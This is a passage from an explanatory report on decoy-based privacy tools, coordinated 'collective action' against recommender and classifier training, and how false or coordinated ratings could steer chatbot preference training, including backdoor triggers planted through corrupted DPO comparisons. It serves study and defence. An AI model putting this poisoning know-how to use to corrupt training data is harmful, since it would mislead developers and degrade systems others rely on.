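Small differences in the second rate, the share of decoys mistaken for real searches, matter because decoys can greatly outnumber real searches. Suppose someone makes 100 searches in a month while TrackMeNot, running day and night, sends 7,200 decoys. At the reported rates, the search engine would keep about 49 real searches and one or two decoys, so about 97% of the resulting profile would be real. If it instead mistook 1% of the decoys for real searches, it would keep 72 decoys alongside the 49 real ones, and most of the profile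 would be decoys.

Sending more decoys did not help. In a test with one person's searches, the classifier with the most consistent results recovered 56.25% of the real searches at every decoy rate, from the slowest setting to ten a minute. The extra decoys were of the same recognisable kind, so the classifier could discard them just as easily.

The search engine needed a record of the person's searches from before they installed TrackMeNot. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on someone else's history, the classifiers recovered none of the real searches of the three people tested. A person who opened a new account and ran TrackMeNot from the first day would therefore have been much safer from this method.

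The test may exaggerate how easy the decoys were to spot. The real searches dated from 2006, while the decoys came from news feeds several years later, so a classifier could recognise some decoys because they referred to later events. Peddinti and Saxena argue that most searches do not depend on the date, but acknowledge that taking the training and test decoys from the same period may have helped the classifiers. For ten of the 60 people, they report a recovery rate of almost 100%, but also show one classifier mistaking more than half of the decoys for real searches, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.02% for that error. The average recovery rate among the other 50 people was about 39%.

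However, the classifiers were off-the-shelf programs with default settings, and a real search engine would usually have more than two months of history. Peddinti and Saxena (2014), in *Web search query privacy*, reached the same conclusion about TrackMeNot and extended it to Tor, a network that hides a search's origin by sending it through a series of relays.

An observer can sometimes pick out a TrackMeNot user's real searches even without that user's search history, because a person's searches in one sitting tend to be related, while TrackMeNot picks each decoy at random from a list of 100 to 200 phrases. Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, grouped searches by similarity of meaning and assumed that the largest group was real. In two samples from a single day, of 79 and 131 searches, everything in the largest group was real, but it contained only 15%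 and 25% of the person's searches. In a sample of 305 searches, 87% of the largest group was real. The method failed on the largest sample, of 600 searches, where most of the group was decoys, because over several days TrackMeNot sends enough phrases for the decoys to form groups of their own. Al-Rfou and colleagues conclude that the tool protects people better over long periods than over short ones. They had only three users, so the percentages are rough.

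These studies all measured how well TrackMeNot hides one person's interests. None tested whether it spoils a search engine's data about people in general, or whether anyone at a search engine noticed a protest.

### Random noise and a consistent false interest

In those tests, the researchers themselves acted as the search engine. Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2017), in *Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, instead used the ads Google displayed as evidence of what it had learned. They ran search sessions on sensitive subjects such as health, money problems and sexual orientation. At intervals they inserted a fixed test search and checked whether the ads beside its results pointed to the sensitive subject. They considered a person's privacy lost when, on the balance of probabilities, the ads reflected an interest in that subject more than in any other.

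Without an effective defence, three to five revealing searches were enough to reach that point for every subject tested. Adding random searches or misleading clicks gave some protection to an isolated search but made little difference over a longer session, even with a very high proportion of noise. The paper also cites another research team's attack that identified 45.3% of TrackMeNot queries by comparing them with what was already known about the user.

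Searching for a proxy topic, one that interests advertisers but not the user, did work. Someone worried about bankruptcy might also run a series of searches about buying a car. Google's ads then followed the false interest, and the user could plausibly deny the sensitive one, again for every subject tested. A proxy topic works better than random decoys because it gives the search engine a second clear pattern to follow, while random decoys are spread across many topics and leave the real interest as the clearest pattern in the data. Similarly, in the report's first worked example, one-sided votes could reverse a ranking but random votes could not.

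A proxy topic exploits how quickly Google learns. If three to five searches can reveal a real interest, a similar number can probably establish a false one. Google could make this harder by giving each search less weight, but its ads would then adapt more slowly to real changes in people's interests. The test can only detect learning that affects ads, so Google may have recorded the sensitive interest without showing it. Mac Aonghusa and Leith also expect search engines to adapt to such defences.

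### Automatic ad clicks

Howe and Nissenbaum released AdNauseam in 2014 with the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv. It blocks trackers, hides ads and clicks on them in the background. Users can set the share of ads it clicks on from 0 to 100%. Raising the share makes the protest more obvious but the tool easier to detect. AdNauseam also collects the ads so that users can see what advertisers believe about them.

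With the default settings, users see ads only on websites that promise not to track visitors, so there are no real clicks for the decoy clicks to hide from trackers. An ordinary ad blocker would protect their click data just as well. Howe and Nissenbaum instead defend the clicking on the grounds that it may make the pooled data less valuable, which would also protect people who don't use the tool, and that it expresses an objection to tracking that advertisers cannot mistake for a dislike of how ads look.

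Howe and Nissenbaum did not measure either of these effects in their 2017 evaluation of AdNauseam. They loaded between 15 and 85 popular web pages, depending on the test, and recorded how many outside companies each page contacted, how long it took to load and how much memory it used. AdNauseam did better on all three measures than AdBlock Plus, a popular blocker, and better than a browser with no blocker. It did worse than uBlock Origin, on which its own blocking is based. These results show that AdNauseam is a practical ad blocker. Howe and Nissenbaum left to future work whether advertising networks register the decoy clicks and whether the clicks change anyone's profile.

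To protect users from malicious ads, AdNauseam sends the request that a click would produce but does not run any code that comes back. Howe and Nissenbaum found that a network can exclude these clicks by replying with code that the browser must run before a click counts. Even if the clicks count, clicking on every ad could confirm some of the network's guesses, since it chose many of those ads to match the person's existing profile.

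In January 2017 Google went further than filtering and removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store. The developers had by then distributed more than 50,000 copies in about six months, mostly through that store. Google also blocked manual installation, which cut users off from their saved data. It said that an extension must have a single clear purpose, and later that an extension should not both block and hide ads. Howe and Nissenbaum point out that other blockers do both and remained in the store. *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025) lists AdNauseam as available for Firefox, Opera, Edge and Brave, and says that Chrome users have to install it by hand.

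In January 2021 MIT Technology Review published an article by Lee McGuigan on an experiment, conducted with Nissenbaum, that tested whether Google counts decoy clicks. The experiment used a test website with Google ads, an advertiser's account that paid for clicks and a publisher's account that earned money from them. Google billed for decoy clicks from browsers operated by people and from three of four automated browsers. The publisher's account earned about $100.

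This is good evidence that at least some of Google's filters let the clicks through, but it does not show that the clicks distorted anyone's profile, because a company can charge for a click and still ignore it when inferring a user's interests. The experiment measured an economic effect. The advertiser paid for the clicks, the website earned money from them, and Google normally keeps a share of what advertisers pay. Google would lose money only if advertisers began to distrust its clicks and spent less, which is what Howe and Nissenbaum hope for. With some 50,000 copies in circulation, there were probably too few decoy clicks to have that effect.

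### Decoys chosen by a learned model

Zhang, Psounis and colleagues (2021), in *HARPO*, built a tool that learns which decoys mislead a tracker most. Harpo uses reinforcement learning, the technique that also trains chatbots on people's feedback, but its reward is the size of the tracker's mistakes. It works as follows:

1. One network converts the text of the last 20 pages the person visited into a list of numbers.
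2. A second network uses these numbers to choose one of 193 categories of product, and the tool opens a page from that category in a hidden tab.
3. A stand-in for the tracker predicts how the visit will change the person's profile, and Harpo receives a higher reward the more wrong the profile becomes. A penalty can discourage it from choosing the same pages repeatedly.

Harpo uses stand-in models because real trackers respond too slowly. Oracle, then a large broker of advertising data, let people see the interest segments it had assigned to them, but new segments took about two days to appear. The team therefore recorded how Oracle and several advertisers reacted to 10,000 simulated browsing histories and trained the models to predict those reactions.

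They then tested Harpo on Oracle's real system and on real advertisers' bids, with decoys making up about one in ten page visits. The table shows the share of a person's segments that appeared only because of the decoys, first for simulated browsing and then for browsing histories from the AOL logs. The last column shows the change in the average bid to display an ad for simulated browsing.

| Decoys | False segments, simulated browsing | False segments, AOL browsing | Advertisers' bids |
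|---|---|---|---|
| Random ad links, as a version of AdNauseam | 13% | 5.5% | 1.2 times as high |
| Fixed list of pages from TrackThis, a Mozilla tool | 33% | 13% | 0.9 times |
| Random product pages | 33% | 24% | 1.7 times |
| Product pages, favouring categories that misled the tracker before | 31% | 19% | 2.1 times |
| Harpo | 43% | 45% | 6.3 times |

Much of Harpo's advantage over AdNauseam in the simulated case came from the kind of page it visits. Visiting random product pages produced 33% false segments, and using learning to choose the pages added ten percentage points. Learning mattered more for the AOL histories and for bids. The AdNauseam figures are only a rough guide to how well the real extension works, because they come from an adaptation that visited ad links collected from many websites, whereas the extension clicks on the ads on the page a person is reading.

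Harpo was better at adding false interests than at removing true ones. On average, the simulated profiles gained 3.9 segments and lost 1.3. Together with the 43% figure, this implies that a typical profile went from about six true segments to five true ones and four false ones. An advertiser who bought this profile would waste a lot of money, but someone who wanted to keep a pregnancy or an illness secret would probably find it still listed. Harpo's main measures are therefore better suited to judging how much it distorts a profile than whether it hides a particular interest. The team also trained and tested Harpo on the 20 of 121 segments that their stand-in models predicted best, so it may work less well on the others.

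Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on examples of browsing with and without decoys, so that it could recognise people who use an obfuscation tool. They plot its errors against the amount of privacy gained. The detector found users more easily when the tools added more decoys. For the same level of privacy, Harpo was the hardest to detect, followed closely by both kinds of product-page decoys. The ad links and the fixed list were by far the easiest to detect.

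Recognising a Harpo user is easier than the task Peddinti and Saxena set their classifiers, which had to decide whether each search was real. A tracker that detects Harpo can ignore the whole profile, but it still cannot identify which of the nine segments are true. Peddinti and Saxena also assume that the search engine has the person's searches from before they installed the tool, whereas Harpo's tracker has no record of their browsing without decoys. The classifiers could not recover TrackMeNot users' real searches without the right history, so the tracker's lack of decoy-free history may account for a good part of Harpo's apparent strength. Zhang and colleagues note that a website can check whether a page is open in a background tab, which would expose Harpo's visits unless the browser conceals the tab's status.

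### Keeping good recommendations

Hiding their interests from YouTube gives users worse recommendations, whereas people who hide them from a search engine may not miss the targeted ads. Decoys can also attach unwanted interests to a person. Peddinti and Saxena mention the risk that TrackMeNot will run searches about drugs or bombings that appear to come from its user. Harpo partly addresses this problem by letting users choose segments for it to leave alone. In a test with five protected segments out of 20, the average number of changes to the protected ones fell from 0.71 to 0.12 per person, and Harpo was no less effective on the other 15.

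Members of the same team later took a different approach with De-Harpo, a tool for YouTube. It adds decoy videos to a person's watch history, so YouTube bases its recommendations on a mixture of real and false interests. A second model on the user's side then estimates what YouTube would have recommended without the decoys. It uses the mixed history, YouTube's recommendations in response, and the real history, which YouTube never receives separately.

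De-Harpo aims to hide a person's interests from the platform without giving up the service. Suppose a woodworker's decoys are about football and make-up. YouTube recommends videos on all three subjects, and De-Harpo keeps the ones about woodworking. YouTube cannot do the same because it cannot tell which interest is real. The recommendations lose some precision, since YouTube has fewer places left for woodworking videos and predicts less accurately which ones this person would like. De-Harpo is poorly suited to protest because nobody could detect the protest.

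### Who moves first

Tests of these tools give different results partly because one side usually gets to study the other before choosing what to do. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. For example, suppose a tool can create decoys that imitate either news searches or shopping searches, and a search engine can build a filter for only one of them. If the tool's developers commit to news searches first, the search engine builds the news filter and catches every decoy. If the search engine commits first, the developers imitate the other kind of search and the filter catches none of the decoys.

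The side that moves first loses nothing by doing so if it chooses at random with equal odds. A tool that chooses between news and shopping decoys this way gets half of them past either filter, even if the search engine knows the odds. A search engine that chooses its filter the same way catches half of the decoys, whatever the tool does.

Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot. Anyone can download the tool, so they could run their own copy and collect as many decoy searches as they needed. Its random choices did not hide the decoys, because they varied the wording while the decoys as a whole remained recognisably different from the user's own searches. Randomness helps only if it varies the features that a filter uses to tell decoys from real searches.

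The team trained Harpo on the reactions of Oracle and the advertisers before using it against them, so Harpo moved second in its main test. When they trained it only on Oracle's segments and tested it on advertisers' bids, the average bid roughly doubled, compared with a sixfold increase after training on bids. The detector then moved after Harpo and learned from its decoys. In a full contest, Harpo would next retrain against the detector, so each published result describes one round.

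Moving first can be an advantage when the two sides' interests are not completely opposed, because the leader can make a promise or a threat that changes what the follower wants to do. AdNauseam's default setting works as such a promise, since it neither hides nor clicks on ads on websites that commit to not tracking visitors. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that ads chosen without tracking are worth about 52% less. If AdNauseam users bring in nothing while a website tracks its visitors, the website would earn more by giving up tracking once over 52% of its visitors used the tool. A few tens of thousands of users are far too few to reach that share. The incentive is weaker still if Google pays websites for the decoy clicks, as it did in the 2021 experiment, because tracking websites then earn money from AdNauseam users too.

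Google's ban shows that a company may be able to counter an obfuscation tool without detecting its decoys. Google runs the store, the browser and the advertising network, so it could make the tool harder to get.

### Obfuscation compared with robust training

Trackers that filter decoys and developers who filter false votes face the same problem, with similar results. Filters work well against familiar kinds of false signals and badly when they have no reliable data for comparison. TrackMeNot's decoys were easy to remove because the classifiers had thousands of examples of them and a history of the real person. In SafetyMix, the benchmark of simulated trolls, filtering made results worse when trolls supplied all the subtle unsafe text. The successful proxy topics also presented Google with a coherent false interest that it had no obvious reason to doubt.

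A search engine's filter can compare a person's searches today with their earlier ones, but a chatbot developer's filter more often has to compare a vote with other people's votes, because most users have cast too few for a useful personal record. A long personal history makes sudden changes in behaviour easier to spot, though a filter might wrongly flag a new parent or a newly diagnosed patient as a user of an obfuscation tool.

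Discarding real data could also do more harm to a chatbot developer than to a search engine. Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers removed almost all decoys but also about half of the real searches. The remaining half would still reveal a lot about a user. In the earlier example of a rare disease, 36 false votes produced a tie, but 18 would be enough if a filter discarded half of the honest votes at random and missed the false ones.

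Whether a high detection rate is bad for people who send false signals depends on their goal. A rater who wants to change a chatbot fails if the developer drops their votes, but a person who wants privacy may welcome being dropped, provided that the company stops using all their data and doesn't just remove the decoys. An advertising network has a reason not to drop people, because it earns money from their profiles. Howe and Nissenbaum argue that tracking would stop being worthwhile if enough users were ignored.

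De-Harpo generates the false signals itself, so it can remove their effects without having to infer which signals are false. No method of robust training has a record of which signals are false, and a developer could get one only from the people who are trying to mislead the system.

### From searches and clicks to chatbot ratings

Results about searches and clicks apply best to signals that a system collects constantly and uses to adapt to one person. A chatbot that remembers what its user asks about and adapts to them resembles a search engine that profiles its users, and decoy conversations might distort its profile as decoy searches distort a search engine's. Behaviour that a developer records automatically, such as whether a programmer keeps code written by Cursor's model, also somewhat resembles clicks. This signal is harder to fake, however, because the programmer would have to keep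 bad code or delete good code.

Decoy ratings would do little to hide a chatbot user's interests, because the prompts reveal them. A false thumbs-down on an answer about bankruptcy still shows that the person asked about it. False ratings could at most hide the user's tastes, such as a preference for blunt answers or for one political slant. To hide their interests, users would need decoy prompts. A language model could probably write more natural ones than TrackMeNot's random phrases, but a company could also use language models to look for them.

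Automatic ratings would also be easy to notice. Most people rate answers so rarely that a tool that rated ten an hour would stand out. One that rated as rarely as real users do would be hard to detect but would have almost no influence. People who use AdNauseam face the same tradeoff when they set how often it clicks, but clicks on the web are common enough that it can click more often without standing out.

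The largest difference is that many chatbot developers pool ratings to train one model for everyone. A tool like Harpo needs to mislead a tracker about only one person, and decoys can make up a tenth of the activity the tracker sees from that person. In a pooled reward signal, one person's decoys are a tiny part of the data. A privacy tool that voted at random for thousands of people would probably do a chatbot little harm, because random votes weaken a ranking without reversing it, but one that made them all vote the same way on the same subject could change what the chatbot learns.

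## Theory and experiments on users who coordinate their data

People can agree to vote the same way without using a tool. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be for such coordination to change what a system learns. They had in mind people such as freelancers on gig platforms, where algorithms rank and label workers. They regard the group's members as pursuing legitimate interests, although the techniques resemble poisoning.

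### How a small group plants a pattern

Their basic case is a classifier, a system that assigns items to categories. Suppose a platform trains one to predict freelancers' skills from their résumés. The group chooses a pattern that few other people use, such as an unusual dash after every 20 words, and a target category, such as "software developer". Each member adds the pattern to their résumé and changes its label to that category. The platform then trains the classifier on everyone's résumés. The group's success is the chance that adding the pattern to a randomly chosen résumé makes the classifier pick the target category.

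Hardt and colleagues prove that:

success ≥ 1 − (1 − α)/α × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε) × ξ

- α is the group's share of the data, so (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary examples for each of the group's.
- ξ is the share of ordinary examples that already contain the pattern.
- Δ measures how strongly ordinary examples with the pattern point to a different category. It is 0 if the group's category is already the most likely one, and at most 1.
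- ε measures how far the classifier is from making the best possible predictions. It is 0 for a perfect classifier, and the guarantee disappears as it approaches 1/2.

A group might supply 1% of the data and use a pattern found in 0.1% of ordinary examples. With a perfect classifier (ε = 0) and the strongest possible opposition (Δ = 1), the formula subtracts 99 × 0.001, or 0.099, from 1, so the group succeeds at least 90% of the time.

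The guarantee is this high because, among examples that contain the pattern, the group's outnumber ordinary ones by about ten to one. The remaining 10% allows for kinds of résumé where ordinary examples might outnumber the group's, since résumés with the same dashes still differ in their other words. Those kinds can account for at most 9.9% of cases.

The table shows the guaranteed success for other sizes, again with ε = 0 and Δ = 1.

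| Group's share of the data | Pattern in 0.01% of ordinary data | Pattern in 0.1% | Pattern in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | none |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 1% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 98% | 81% |

A group can therefore make up for small numbers by choosing a rarer pattern. The 61 voters in the earlier example of a rare disease had the same advantage, since few honest users rated the answers those voters targeted. A less accurate classifier is harder to steer, because it follows the data less closely. With ε = 0.25, the guarantee for the 1% group falls from 90% to 80%.

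Members often cannot change their labels, or don't want to lie about their skills. In that case, only members who belong to the target category add the pattern, so every label stays true. This works less well when the category is unlikely. If every kind of résumé has at least a 50% chance of belonging to the category, a 1% group is still guaranteed 90% success with a perfect classifier. If the chance can be as low as 10%, the same guarantee requires a 9% group.

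A group can also try to make the classifier ignore a feature, such as the length of a video or a person's sex. Members then submit the label that would be most likely without knowing that feature. This takes many more people, because the group has to outweigh ordinary examples everywhere, not only where a rare pattern occurs. If seeing the feature changes the probability of a label by one percentage point on average, a 90% guarantee requires the group to supply about 17% of the data.

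### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a gig platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict up to ten computing skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different groups and settings. For their pattern, they inserted a small dash every 20 words, using a character that none of the original résumés contained. To measure success, they added this pattern to all the test résumés.

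When members could change both text and labels, the group reliably controlled the prediction with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category. That was roughly 250 to 1,250 résumés, or about 1% of all the data for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model included the category among its predicted skills but did not reliably rank it first.

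The ranking improved sharply when the team replaced some of the other training labels with random ones, which weakened the evidence for competing categories. Less training made both strategies less effective, as the theory predicts. Changing the spacing of the dashes had little effect.

These results assume that the group already exists, but people may prefer to let others do the work. In a simple model from the same paper, a member gains the group's success rate S minus a cost c, while an outsider gains γS. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c/(1 − γ). If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the group succeeds more than 40% of the time.

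The dash helps only people who know to use it. But if patients coordinate their ratings and get a chatbot's answers about their disease corrected, every patient benefits equally, whether or not they took part. γ is therefore 1, and by this reasoning joining isn't worthwhile at any success rate. Such a group needs members who value taking part for other reasons, such as loyalty or anger.

### Fans who add a song to their playlists

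In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans who act together to get a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. Each fan adds the song to one playlist and changes nothing else. The researchers used a public version of a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on playlists from a set of one million made by American Spotify users.

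The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which. Small groups do best when each fan puts the new song directly after the rarest song in their playlist. Nearly half the tracks in the data appear only once, so the recommender has almost no other evidence about what should follow them. Larger groups do better by putting the new song just before a popular one, since many fans then strengthen the same association.

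Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification by dividing the share of test playlists for which the system recommended the song by the share of training playlists that the fans had changed.

| Fans' share of playlists | Song at a random position | Song after the rarest track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16 |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 11 |

Amplification peaked at about 25, when the song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many fans this took, with 60 playlists in one place and 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists, in another.

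A song with high amplification can still reach few listeners. When fans control 0.02% of playlists, an amplification of 23 means the system recommends the song for about 0.5% of listeners' playlists. When fans controlled 2% of playlists, the popular-song strategy had an amplification of only about 10, but the system recommended the song for about 20% of all playlists.

To find the rarest song, the fans need to know how common each song is across the whole service. As a substitute, the researchers used stream counts they collected from Spotify in 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. With these counts, a group with 1% of playlists got more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information.

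Each recommendation of the new song replaces a recommendation of another song. The displaced songs ranged from obscure to very popular, and no other song lost nearly as many recommendations as the new song gained. When fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations replaced a song that suited the listener. The recommendations that the fans themselves received also stayed as good as before.

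The harm to other artists was therefore small and widely spread, but the study tested only one song at a time. It also chose the fans at random from playlist owners. Real fans of one artist probably have similar tastes, so their playlists would place the song in less varied contexts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner point out that a star's fans, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. If every artist's fans used it, they would compete for the same limited number of recommendations.

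### Several groups at once

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to such competition in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. For a perfect classifier, other groups reduce the first group's guarantee by the product of two quantities. One is the share of the other groups' examples that contain the first group's pattern. The other is the combined size of the groups that want a different category, relative to the size of the first group.

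Suppose a rival group with 2% of the data wants a different category from the 1% group in the earlier example. If 5% of the rival's examples contain the 1% group's pattern, the guarantee falls by 0.05 × 2, or ten percentage points, to about 80%. If half do, there is no guarantee left. If the two groups want the same category, no amount of overlap between their patterns lowers the guarantee.

Groups can overlap without knowing it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each inserting a character of its choice. Groups that targeted the same category did not noticeably harm each other, but when they used the same character for different categories, both were somewhat less successful. In the study's worst case, a group's success rate fell from almost 100% when it acted alone to about 25%.

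The most surprising conflict arose between groups that used different characters and wanted different categories. The groups did well when both characters appeared occasionally in ordinary résumés, and even helped each other when they were small. But they interfered with each other when neither character appeared in any résumé, because the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, treated the two unfamiliar characters as identical. The groups were unknowingly using the same pattern, and one needed about twice as many members as the other to succeed. Choosing the rarest possible pattern, as the theorem recommends, can therefore backfire if another group does the same.

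The same paper includes a direct test on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Two groups of 10, 20 or 50 users each picked the ten films their members rated highest. They then gave those films either five stars, to promote them, or one star, to demote them. The one-star ratings were deliberately misleading, because the group's members liked the films. The researchers measured how often the films appeared in users' top ten recommendations.

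Two groups helped each other if both were promoting films or both were demoting them. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though the researchers had picked groups with very different tastes. Fans promoting one film could therefore weaken a protest against another without knowing about the protest. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

A group's own mistakes can hurt it as much as a rival can. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had some members of a résumé group insert the wrong character or put it in the wrong places. In some settings, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% of the data and a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data, against 0.225%), so the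 other members' mistakes seem to have actively reduced its success. A company could exploit this by having people join the group and deliberately follow the instructions badly.

To predict its chances of success, a group needs information about everyone else. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, developed methods for a group to estimate its effect from observable data before it acts, and tested them on product evaluations. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended this approach to several groups. A group that knows nothing about the others has to assume the worst about them, but it gets a better guarantee if it knows even some totals about their plans. In this framework, allies who give the group's pattern the same label also count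 in its favour.

These guarantees are very conservative. For example, a group might have 1% of the data and a single pattern that nobody else uses, with two possible categories, a perfect classifier and no rivals. The 2026 formula gives this group no guarantee at 95% confidence until it has about 145,000 members. In the résumé experiment, fewer than 125 were enough. The gap is large because the group must use its own members' data to infer how rarely everyone else uses the pattern, and the formula allows for a wide margin of error. The lack of a guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a real group would fail.

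### Training that limits each person's influence

A developer who wants to resist dishonest raters can limit how much any one person's data changes the model. Differential privacy does this in order to protect personal information. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely change the probability of any result of training:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

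Here ε is a privacy level, and a lower value means stronger privacy. It is unrelated to the ε in the theorem on patterns. Apart from a tiny allowance δ, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1 and by at most about 3.3 million at ε = 15.

In *Crowding Out the Noise* (2026, first released in 2025), Solanki, Bhange and colleagues tested how private training affects collective action. At each training step, the standard private method they used shrinks any example's pull on the model that exceeds a set limit, and adds random noise to the combined pull. The shrinking weakens the group's push towards its goal, and the noise moves the model in random directions, but a larger group pushes harder against the same amount of noise.

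The researchers trained models on the résumés, on two collections of images and on bank marketing records, at six privacy levels from ε = 15 to ε = 1 and without privacy. For each level, they looked for the smallest group that could achieve a success rate close to 100%. On all four datasets, stronger privacy required a larger group.

Private training does not stop a large enough group, and its formal guarantee weakens quickly as groups grow. For a group of k people, the exponent becomes kε, so at ε = 1 the guarantee allows ten people to change a probability by a factor of about 22,000. Solanki and colleagues also found that stronger privacy made the models less accurate. They conclude that a company could not use private training to block a sizeable group without making its own model uncompetitive.

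Private training reduces the influence of trolls and people with a fair complaint alike, because it takes no account of why someone's data is unusual. People with unusual needs may also lose influence, even if they never coordinate. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier findings that private training reduces accuracy for minority groups. One would expect this if training treats a small minority's data much as it treats a small collective's. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that companies use privacy as an excuse to weaken collective action, although they consider it possible. Privacy can also help a group, since people may be more willing to join if they are harder to identify.

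### Trolls and honest minorities

User-level filtering is more selective because it removes only users whose record looks suspicious. But a filter that flags users for disagreeing with the majority cannot distinguish a troll from someone with different needs.

Suppose 1,000 people rate pairs of answers, one with a table and one with a plain list. Fifty are blind and always vote for the list because tables are tedious to hear through a screen reader. The other 950 choose the table 80% of the time, so tables get 76% of all votes. A filter that drops people who usually disagree with the majority removes the fifty blind users and raises this share to 80%. The data now looks cleaner, and the learned reward gap in favour of tables rises from 1.15 to 1.39.

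If the fifty blind users were instead fifty trolls who like tables but always vote against them, the recorded votes would be identical. Any filter that uses only votes must therefore make the same decision in both cases, and more votes of the same kind would not help distinguish the two cases.

The developer needs other evidence to tell honest votes from dishonest ones. A question with a known answer can expose a liar, but whether a table is better than a list has no correct answer. Asking people for their reasons might help. Checking whether they use a screen reader might also help, but it would require collecting sensitive information. Evidence of coordination is a poor guide, because blind users who organised a campaign might vote the same way in the same week, just as a group of trolls would.

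The filtering experiments by Ju and colleagues could not measure this harm, because every message had a correct label and any disagreement with it was an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* comes closer to measuring it. Removing inconsistent annotators reversed nearly a fifth of its majority verdicts on harmfulness, but this does not show whether the people removed were careless or held a minority view.

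There is some evidence of a related harm when a developer pools everyone's votes without filtering. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons, and the researchers trained a single reward model on those from three-quarters of the raters. It predicted one group's choices correctly 56% of the time, but the other two groups' only 40% and 41%. When the researchers sorted the votes into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each, accuracy rose to 64–73% for all three groups.

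Gopinadh and colleagues call the two badly served groups minorities, but all three groups had 20 members, so size cannot explain the difference. The pooled model was also right only 47% of the time overall, which is worse than tossing a coin. The experiment is too small and artificial to show how much real minorities lose, but it suggests another drawback of filtering. A developer who discards unusual raters also discards the data needed to train a reward model that suits them.

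### From classifiers and playlists to chatbot ratings

Two hundred false votes have the same effect on training whether 200 people cast one each or one person casts them all, unless the developer records who cast them. The experiments that trained language models on planted false feedback therefore also test collective action with perfect coordination. A backdoor trigger, for example, works like the dash in the résumés.

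Those experiments suggest that the classifier results carry over better to DPO than to training with a separate reward model. Sanderson and colleagues could plant a backdoor through DPO by corrupting a small share of the comparisons. With a separate reward model, corrupting even a larger share had almost no effect unless they had also corrupted an earlier stage. Solanki and colleagues leave open whether groups have the most influence through a model's initial training data, its later fine-tuning data or people's preferences.

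The theorem also assumes that the system will pick whatever category the data favours, but preference tuning usually penalises moving away from the starting model. Chatbot users can also reward only replies that the model already gives, whereas fans can add any song to a playlist. Groups should therefore find it easier to make a chatbot's existing behaviour more common than to teach it something new. Hilel and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where false votes made an insecure coding habit common but had little effect on the facts that the model stated freely.

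Chatbot ratings may be easier to influence than résumés in one respect, because every freelancer has a résumé but few users rate a chatbot's answers. The Google developers whom Nam and colleagues studied rated about 0.6% of turns. If 1% of users agreed to rate every answer they received while everyone else rated 0.6% of theirs, the 1% would supply about 63% of all ratings.

A developer could prevent this by counting at most one rating per user each month. If a tenth of the other users rated anything that month, the group's share would fall to about 9%. That is still nine times its share of users and about the same as the corrupted share in most of the experiments by Hilel and colleagues.

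## What people do in practice: experiments, surveys and public incidents

Nearly all the dishonest raters in the chatbot experiments were simulated or played by researchers. Real people also give misleading feedback, and the best evidence comes from music and video services, where many of them do it to get better recommendations for themselves. Chatbot incidents have had more publicity, but in most of them people corrupted something other than ratings.

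### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them later. In their model, a naive user reacts to each item as if nothing came after it, while a strategic user tries to get the most enjoyment from the whole series of recommendations. Suppose someone would get 2 units of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that watching it will fill their next ten recommendations with cat videos, each 1 unit less enjoyable than the usual mix. A naive user would watch the video, while a strategic user would skip it, giving up 2 units now to avoid losing 10 later.

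The strategic user would watch the video if they believed that it was the last one or that the platform ignored what people watch. Cen and colleagues therefore varied both beliefs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in very unusual ways. Each person used a music player built for the study in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it.

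At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They told the others that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no such information. In fact, the player chose all the songs in both sessions at random, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

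Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. Participants given no information fell in between. The listening-time group did not listen for longer on average, but there were weak signs that they varied their listening time more, as people would if they stayed with songs they wanted more of and quickly skipped the rest.

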